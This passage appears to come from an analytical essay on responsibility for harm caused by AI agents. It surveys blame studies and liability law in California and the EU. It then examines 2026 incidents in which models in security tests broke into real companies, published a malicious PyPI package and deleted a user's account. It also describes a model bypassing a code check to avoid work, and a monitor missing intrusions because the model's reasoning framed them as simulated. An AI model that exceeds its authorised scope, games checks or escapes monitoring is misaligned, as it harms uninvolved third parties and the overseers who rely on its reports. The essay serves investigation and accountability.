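| Version of the story | Causation: user | Causation: AI | Blame: user | Blame: AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
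| The user chose both the goal and the hacking | 82 | 62 | 87 | 47 |
| The user chose the goal and the AI chose the hacking | 51 | 80 | 50 | 74 |
| The AI chose both | 48 | 78 | 49 | 73 |

The first version is misuse, in which a person deliberately uses an AI system to do harm. The other two are closer to misalignment, in which the system pursues aims or uses means that its user did not want.

Participants gave the user a causation score of 51 in the second version, which is much lower than 82 but still substantial. We would expect a score close to zero if they thought the AI's choice broke the causal chain. The drop may not be entirely due to the AI's choice, because ordering a hacking is wrong and asking only for money is not. Whether the AI chose only the means or the goal as well also made no significant difference.

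In the third study, with 160 participants, the AI gave the instructions and a person acted on them. A person who hacked on an AI's orders received a blame rating of 87, compared with the 47 an AI had received for hacking on a person's orders. When the other party had asked only for money, a person who chose to hack received 94, compared with 74 for an AI. Carro and Lagnado suggest that participants saw the AI as less autonomous, and so less free to depart from its instructions.

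The fourth study, with 159 participants in the final analysis, added the company that developed the AI. In one version, the user ordered the hacking, and the developer had discovered in testing that the system could attack banks but released it anyway to beat its competitors. Participants gave the user and the developer similar scores for causation. They blamed the user more, but thought the developer was better able to foresee the outcome. In the other version, the user asked only for money, and the developer had skipped the security tests. Participants rated the developer about as much a cause as the AI that did the hacking. Adding the developer lowered the scores of the user who had asked only for money, but made little difference to the AI's scores.

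This is some evidence that people don't see a responsibility gap where Matthias did. Even when participants regarded the AI as a major cause, they looked for a person who should have known better, though this doesn't show that they were right to do so.

The last study, with 160 participants, described the AI as two parts, a language model that planned the hacking and a tool that carried it out. When the AI had chosen to hack, participants gave the tool 78 for causation and the model 69. They gave the user only 25, compared with 51 when the story described a single system, and the user's blame fell from 50 to 28. The user had done the same thing in both stories, and participants scored each party separately, so they could have blamed the model and the tool without blaming the user less. A jury might similarly blame an engineer less if her lawyer described the agent as a model, a tool and some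 connecting software.

All five studies used a story about hacking banks, and people may divide responsibility differently when an agent makes an innocent mistake, as in the mix-up.

### Liability without a theory of action

Under existing law, one party can be liable for what another does. In law, an "agent" is someone who acts on behalf of another person, the *principal*. If a delivery driver carelessly knocks down a cyclist while on his round, his employer usually has to compensate the cyclist, even though the careless driving was the driver's own action.

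Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, propose treating AI programs in a similar way. They think that current programs do not have intentions as humans do. Since many laws make liability depend on intention, a company might avoid liability by giving a program work that it would otherwise have given to a person. They suggest two remedies:

- Courts should presume, where necessary, that an AI program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of what it does.
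- Courts should hold the people who design, maintain and use the program to an *objective standard*, which means asking what a reasonable person would have done, whatever these people actually had in mind.

Under this proposal, where the law demands more than reasonable care, as it does of a trustee managing somebody's savings, it would demand the same of a trustee who uses AI. A company could also be liable for training a program badly, or for offering the public a program it should have known was dangerous.

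These rules are stricter than some that apply to people. In the United States, for example, a politician who sues a newspaper for defamation must show that the newspaper knew its story was false or was reckless about the truth. Without this requirement, people might be too frightened of lawsuits to speak freely. Ayres and Balkin argue that this reason doesn't apply to an AI program, because it has no liberty to protect and fear does not silence it. That is true, but the company that runs the program may be frightened of lawsuits and may stop it from discussing politicians at all.

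In the mix-up, the presumption about intention would lead a court to treat the agent as having intended to erase the live database, although it didn't, because anyone could foresee that an agent might confuse crm-01 with crm-10. But the presumption is only a way to reach the people behind the agent, whom Ayres and Balkin consider truly responsible, and the customers have lost their records whatever the agent intended. *The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026) proposes factors for deciding when the law should treat an AI system's conduct as intentional for a particular purpose, without making the system a legal person. This approach would preserve more of the difference between the mix-up and the shortcut.

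Ayres and Balkin's approach works only if a court can find somebody behind the agent. Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026) quotes a paper by Shruti Rajagopalan, who observes that AI agents sometimes act with no identifiable human in charge. She argues that making the agent a legal person would not solve this. Corporations, rivers and Hindu idols can all be legal persons, but they have always operated through human officeholders whom the law can question, prosecute and replace.

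### California's rule on autonomous AI

In 2022 Air Canada's chatbot told Jake Moffatt that he could buy a full-fare ticket to his grandmother's funeral and claim a discount afterwards. The airline refused him the discount and argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. A tribunal in British Columbia rejected this argument and ordered the airline to pay him $812.02. The California Senate Rules Committee's bill analysis *AB 316* (2025) cites the case and adds that no defendant is known to have succeeded with such a defence.

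California's Civil Code section 1714.46 has been in force since 1 January 2026. It applies to civil cases against anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm. The defendant may not argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

Business groups objected that the bill might prevent defendants from presenting any evidence about how an AI system had behaved. In response to this concern, the final text lets defendants use any other defence, including evidence about causation or what they could have foreseen, and argue that another person or entity was partly at fault. A court would have good reason to reject an argument that the AI agent is an "entity" with a share of the fault, because that would bring back the excuse that the law excludes.

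The rule removes an excuse but does not make anyone liable. If the engineer's company were in California, its customers would still have to show that the company had done something wrong, such as giving the agent more access than it needed. In the shortcut case, the company could not reply that the agent had made its own choice. In the hidden link case, it could still argue that nobody could have foreseen the loss, and in the planted instruction case, it could point to the stranger's fault. Under California law, the second step of the dilemma fails, but a court need not decide whether the agent acted, so that philosophical question remains open.

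### Europe's rule on defective products

The European Union holds manufacturers to a stricter rule. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) treats software as a product and the developer of an AI system as its manufacturer. The manufacturer must compensate people harmed by a defect in the system, even if it was not careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the law requires or that people are entitled to expect.

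According to the Directive's preamble, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm this behaviour causes. The manufacturer therefore bears the risk of the unpredictability that Matthias thought undermines responsibility. However, manufacturers can usually avoid liability by proving that even the most advanced scientific and technical knowledge of the time could not have revealed the defect.

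The injured person normally has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage. If technical complexity makes either excessively difficult to prove, she need only show that it is likely, and the court will presume it unless the manufacturer rebuts the presumption. She does not have to explain how the AI system works, so she could win without anyone finding out whether the agent was pursuing a goal or what that goal was.

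The Directive also departs from Hart and Honoré's principle. If an outsider exploits a security weakness that makes a product defective, the outsider's act does not reduce the manufacturer's liability to the injured person. An AI agent that readily obeys instructions hidden in other people's notes may well be defective in this way. Its manufacturer would then be fully liable for the harm, even though the outsider acted freely and deliberately.

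Yet the Directive would probably not help anyone in the erased database case. Only individuals can claim under it, and it does not cover the loss of data used for professional purposes, such as a company's customer records. If the agent had instead wiped family photographs from someone's laptop, the owner could claim the cost of restoring them.

EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to write these rules into national law. The rules apply to products that go on the market after 8 December, and a 1985 law still covers older ones. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a law firm's late-summer survey, found that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished, while twelve other countries had draft laws. National laws will still differ. Finland, for example, plans to keep denying manufacturers the defence that nobody could have discovered the defect.

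The Directive applies mainly to those who make and supply products. It usually does not cover a company that carelessly uses someone else's AI agent, so anyone the company harms must rely on other law, such as national rules on negligence. The EU had planned a separate AI Liability Directive but withdrew the proposal. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) reports that recent incidents involving AI agents have intensified the debate over who should answer for them, including when the harm occurs in testing, before the system is sold. *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that by late October 2026, members of the European Parliament were divided over whether to bring the AI liability rules back.

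## The criteria applied to incidents of 2025 and 2026

In 2026 several companies discovered that their AI agents, during security tests, had entered the computer systems of outsiders nobody had asked them to attack. The fullest account concerns Claude, Anthropic's family of language models. Anthropic published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* on 30 July 2026. In September, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* added a fourth incident and partly revised Anthropic's view of the first three.

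All four happened during capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a fictional organisation's computers and find a piece of secret information, the "flag". The prompts stated that the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had given them access. The prompts also didn't specify which systems were part of the exercise.

### What the models did

In a test, Claude Opus 4.7 had to find the name of a particular user of a fictional company's chat application. It attacked the intended target for about 1,800 steps without success, then found a real company with almost the same name. In its reasoning, it described the website and its 433 users as real, but it assumed the company was part of the exercise because the names matched and it could reach the site from the test network. It downloaded the users' email addresses, read their data, deleted an account and continued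 until it lost access. Three other runs of the same test also attacked the real company.

Claude Mythos 5 had to break into another fictional company. It published a package of harmful code on PyPI, the public site from which programmers install most Python software, expecting the fictional company to install it. Fifteen outside systems ran the package before PyPI removed it, and the model reached a security company's live database through one of them. Early on, it had written that PyPI's protection against bots "smells like the REAL internet". In the next step it wrote that uploading the package to the real PyPI would be a real attack and not okay, but then decided that the internet was probably simulated, partly because the date was in 2026.

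A test of an unreleased research model shut down the model's target machine after 24 hours, before the model had finished. The model went looking for the machine, reached the internet and ran experiments to find out whether the internet was real. Some results were odd, such as implausibly fast replies. The model concluded that it was inside a sealed replica of the entire internet, assumed some neighbouring machines were targets meant for other competitors, and broke into one. Later it recognised the name of a real company, declared the company outside the task and stopped.

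In the fourth incident, in January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable. It tried to abandon the task eight times, but the command for doing so didn't work. It then entered an outside organisation's machine, changed the settings and read one person's private information. It nearly always described the machines it attacked as part of the exercise.

Irregular, the firm that built the first three tests, also tested models for other companies. Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026) reports that Google's Gemini entered three companies' systems in May. Google said that Gemini had mistaken them for authorised targets and stopped when it determined that they were real. Gemini reportedly retrieved no information (Kerns, *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry*, 2026). Gold's *An AI model from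 Meta also hacked another company during testing* reports that Meta's Muse Spark broke into another company's systems, which Meta blamed on a misconfiguration by Irregular.

### Whether the intrusions were the models' own actions

If AI agents can act intentionally, Opus 4.7 intentionally attacked a real company, because it knew that its target was a real company's system. The agent in the mix-up, by contrast, did not know that crm-10 was the live database. Opus 4.7's attack was intentional under the description "attacking a real company" but not under the description "attacking a company that had never agreed to take part." Both descriptions apply to the same attack, so on the same assumption, attacking the unwilling company was also Opus 4.7's own action by Davidson's criterion.

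Mythos 5 intentionally published the package. If it sincerely thought the internet was simulated, it still published harmful code on the real internet, but not intentionally.

The fifteen systems that ran the package are more like the live database in the hidden link. Mythos 5 had not picked out any of them, and when it uploaded the package it did not know that the security company existed. We can say that it harmed that company's scanner only by tracing the consequences of the upload, as the accordion effect allows. But entering the company's database was a separate step. By then the model had identified a particular database and chose to enter it, so the intrusion was intentional under the description "entering this database".

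An account based on trying leads to the same verdicts. All four models were trying to find a flag. Mythos 5 was trying to get the fictional company to install its package, and the fifteen installations resulted from that attempt, although it was not aiming for them. The early Opus 4.6 was also trying to stop, which matters in assessing its fault.

The evidence that Mythos 5 guided what it did is very strong. It needed an account to publish anything. When one email provider was unsuitable, it tried others, then looked for a phone number, and then for money to pay for one, continuing for more than a thousand steps. The misconfiguration gave it a way to reach the internet but sent no commands, so this case is unlike the fault.

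Mythos 5 stopped guiding what happened once the package was public, because it could not control who installed it. Di Nucci's strict version of the guidance criterion therefore implies that Mythos 5 did not infect the fifteen systems. The accordion effect implies that it did, which is more plausible, as was also true in the example of the queen and the king.

Paprzycka's criterion depends mostly on whether the agent can do as others ask. Anthropic tested something close to this by rerunning the Mythos 5 record from points near its harmful actions, with an added reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The model stopped at once in 90% of reruns when the reminder was the last thing it read, but stopped in only 40% when the reminder came three turns earlier. Without a reminder, it never stopped. The model could do as people asked, so the intrusion counts as its own action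 by Paprzycka's criterion, though it often didn't stop when a few turns of its own work followed the request.

The false prompts are better understood as a partial excuse for something the models did than as a reason to deny that they did it. Hart's view is the only one that might require someone who learns that the prompts were false to take back the plain statement that Claude broke into these systems.

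### How much the models were at fault

Anthropic concluded that the models had shown "recklessness", by which it means a tendency to keep trying to solve a task even when this could lead to harm. This meaning is broader than the one in the *Model Penal Code*, because a model that never thought of the risk could be reckless in Anthropic's sense but only negligent under the Code. We therefore need to know what each model was aware of and what it could have checked.

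Opus 4.7 could have asked who had given it permission. When Anthropic reran important moments, the model questioned who owned the system or whether it had authority in only 1.5% of reruns. Anthropic also paused the record at various points and asked the model whether it was authorised to access the system, and it said yes 75% of the time. But when Anthropic then asked who had granted the authorisation and whether it covered a real company's live system, the model conceded every time that it did not have permission.

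When Anthropic asked what the system was, the model gave an average probability of 47% that it belonged to a real company that had an arrangement with the organisers, 27% that it was built for the exercise, and 25% that it belonged to a real company with no connection to the exercise. A one-in-four chance of attacking strangers is a substantial risk, and winning an exercise does not justify taking it. If the model had that doubt during the original run, it was reckless under the Code. But the question may have prompted the doubt, in which case the model was negligent.

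For Mythos 5, the evidence of awareness comes from the original run. The model wrote that publishing the package on the real PyPI would be wrong, but then dismissed the risk on weak grounds. It never systematically tested whether the internet was real. Anthropic showed separate copies of the model each piece of output from the run on its own, and the copies judged that 79% of the pieces probably came from real systems. But during the run, the model clearly labelled what it saw as real in only about 1% of its steps.

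Mythos 5 was reckless because it committed to its plan while it could still see the danger. When Anthropic paused the record shortly after the model had decided on its plan, up to 88% of its answers acknowledged that it might affect real systems. Its decision was reckless even if, by the time it published the package, it had persuaded itself that nobody could get hurt and so was no longer disregarding a risk.

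The research model did check, but it was at fault for how it weighed the results. It described 31% of its evidence as signs of a real internet, while a separate copy that saw the same evidence piece by piece described 66% that way. Its belief that the neighbouring machines were meant for other competitors was also a poor excuse, because even if this had been true, nobody had told it that it could attack other people's targets.

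In July Anthropic gave this model credit for stopping when it recognised a real company, but the reruns show that this good result was partly luck, like Pat's miss. In reruns that started from the moment of recognition, the model stopped within ten steps only 5.5% of the time. If it had the same independent chance of stopping in every further ten steps, its chance of stopping within a hundred would be 1 − 0.945¹⁰, or about 43%. Anthropic doesn't know whether the chances are independent, and if they are not, the model might have continued indefinitely.

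The early Opus 4.6 has the best excuse. It raised the possibility that it was attacking an unrelated organisation in only about 1% of its reasoning, so there is little evidence that it knowingly ignored the risk. It had also repeatedly tried to give up. It may still have been negligent, because it never asked whether it had permission.

These judgements are more severe than Anthropic's first one. In July, Anthropic thought the incidents were closer to an operational failure than a model failure, because Claude kept referring to the internet as a simulation. In September, it wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude had said. According to Xinhua, Google does not regard Gemini's behaviour as misalignment. That may be correct, but a model's apparent belief that its targets were authorised is not enough to show that its behaviour wasn't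 misaligned.

### The people who set up the tests

The models acted on false information that people had given them. CyberScoop reports that Irregular admitted it had "unintentionally" made internet access available. Anthropic acknowledges that it and Irregular could have checked every connection beforehand and watched the logs as the tests ran. It also thinks Claude would probably not have gone onto the internet if the prompts had explained which systems were in scope. The incidents Anthropic reported in July went back to April, but it found them only after a similar disclosure by OpenAI led it to review 141,006 test runs.

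Some failures were specific to one test. Irregular gave a fictional company a name that an active website was already using. In the January incident, a misconfiguration in Anthropic's own software prevented the early Opus 4.6 from abandoning the task. Anthropic therefore bears much of the blame for any damage the model then did, particularly since the model tried to stop eight times.

Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reports Irregular's defence that this was not a "sandbox escape", a sandbox being a sealed environment for running a program safely. If the models didn't break out, they seem less dangerous, but the people who ran the tests bear a larger share of the responsibility, because somebody must have left a way open.

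In the OpenAI incident, by contrast, an agent reached the internet by exploiting a previously unknown weakness, according to Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026). Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's models then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, while trying to cheat on a test. This is more like the shortcut than the mix-up. OpenAI is still responsible for containing its models, but it can't blame the intrusion on an open connection.

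People had also made choices about how the models would behave. Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5, one of which had practised on impossible tasks that rewarded it only for accepting failure. Anthropic released the other version, which its employees found much more usable, and now thinks leaving out this training was a mistake. The decision is directly relevant to the incident because Mythos 5 went to extraordinary lengths to avoid giving up.

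If Blomberg is right about shared blame, none of these human failures automatically reduces the models' fault. The false prompts do weaken the case against the models, because a model told that there is no internet has a reason to think that what looks like the internet is a simulation. That reason doesn't apply to a test by Britain's AI Security Institute, which Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions. The testers had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access, and it took unauthorised actions on the live internet.

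### The deleted account

Opus 4.7's deletion of a user account is a smaller, real case similar to that of the erased database. The model sent a deletion request for a particular email address on a system it had described as real. When Anthropic asked it about its authority, it listed this request among the things it should not have done and said it had probably deleted a real user's record.

The deletion was the model's own action by every criterion that made the intrusion its own. It is less clear whether the model intended the deletion. Erasing the live database in the shortcut was plainly a means to clearing the test one, but Opus 4.7 was looking for a name, and deleting an account is an odd way to find one. It may have sent the request to see how the system would respond. In that case, it risked deleting the account without aiming to. If the account had already been gone and the model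 had sent the same request anyway, that would be some evidence for this reading.

Opus 4.7's belief that it had permission is also a weaker excuse for the deletion than for the intrusion. A company might well let a model test its security, but it would be very unlikely to let the model delete its customers' accounts. So even if the company had been taking part in the exercise, Opus 4.7 would have had a reason to ask before deleting anything.

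### Telling a mistake from a shortcut

*If we had a misalignment warning shot* calls a harmful action a *mistake* if the system did not realise it was causing harm, and *misalignment* if the system knew it was violating the user's intent and went ahead. The harmful act can look the same in both cases. In one proposed exercise, investigators have to tell apart two models that each send money to the wrong email address, which differs from the right one by a single letter. One model does this deliberately. The other does it only because researchers have altered its instructions so that it never sees the right address.

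In a study of Kimi K2 Thinking, a language model that can write software, the model had to add an automatic check to a program and save its work. The check blocked the save because the program already contained many errors. In 13% of runs, the model bypassed the check instead of correcting the errors, although this violated its instructions. Its reasoning often referred to how much work the corrections would take.

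The investigators tested two explanations. If the model was avoiding work, it would cheat less when there were fewer errors to correct, and it did. If it had misunderstood the task, it would sometimes answer that the errors should stay when asked what someone else ought to do, but it never did. They concluded that it had knowingly taken a shortcut, but found no sign that it tried to hide this. Given a choice between a narrow review that would miss the cheating and a broad one that would catch it, the model didn't choose the narrow one more often after cheating.

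The engineer could run the same kind of test on her agent. She could restore both databases and remove all but two of the references that made the shortcut tempting. An agent that erased the live database to save hours of work should now remove the two references and leave the live database alone. An agent that confused crm-01 with crm-10 should make the same mistake again. She could then give the databases very different names, which should help the confused agent but make no difference to one that was taking the shortcut.

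Anthropic made similar changes to the records of its incidents and let the models continue from there:

| Model, and where the rerun began | Change to the record | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7, on finding the real company | None | Acted against the company in about 69% of reruns |
| | Evidence that the company was an established business | About 67% |
| | A notice on the company's system that access was not permitted | About 23%, mostly just reading |
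| | A note from the operator prohibiting access | 0% |
| Mythos 5, on deciding to publish the package | Signs that the internet was real | Said that it might be real far more often (88%, up from 11%), but went ahead about as often as before |
| | A plain statement that the server was on the public internet | Never published the package by its original route |
| Research model, on recognising a real company | None | Stopped in 5.5% of reruns |
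| | A fictitious company name | Never stopped |
| | A statement in its own reasoning that the situation was real | Always stopped |

The results for Opus 4.7 suggest that it wrongly believed it had permission. Evidence that the company was real made no difference, as we would expect if the model already knew this, but evidence that the model had no permission made a large difference.

Mythos 5 fits neither category well. If it had simply mistaken the internet for a simulation, making it doubt the simulation should have made it more cautious. If it had knowingly attacked real systems, a plain statement that they were real should not have stopped it. It seems to have kept a convenient belief until the evidence ruled it out. We often blame people for this kind of self-deception almost as much as for acting knowingly, but a definition based only on whether the system knew does not account for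 it.

The models' written reasoning was useful but could mislead. One of Anthropic's automatic monitors flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's reasoning described a simulation, which led the monitor to classify the actions as harmless. When Anthropic removed the reasoning from the record, the monitor flagged about half. Anthropic also used tools that translate a model's internal activity into words. In 44 of the 234 steps in which Mythos 5 described its surroundings as simulated, these tools picked up a signal that they were real. The tools can produce false descriptions, so this is weak evidence that the model had doubts it did not express.

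AI Investigations' *Open resources for investigating AI incidents* notes that investigators have no shared standard of evidence for cases such as an AI system deleting a live database. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has proposed that investigators ask, among other things, how the agent's reasoning developed, whether it tried to deceive anyone, and whether its training had rewarded similar behaviour. Outside investigators would need complete records, access to the training data and permission to run the models themselves to answer these questions.

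An engineer with one erased database needs less than this, but she has to arrange for it in advance. She needs the complete record of what the agent read and wrote, and a copy of the files as they were when it started. If the agent also used outside services, she can't return those to their earlier state, so she will have to simulate their replies. Without the record and the copy, she would have to rely mainly on the agent's own explanation.
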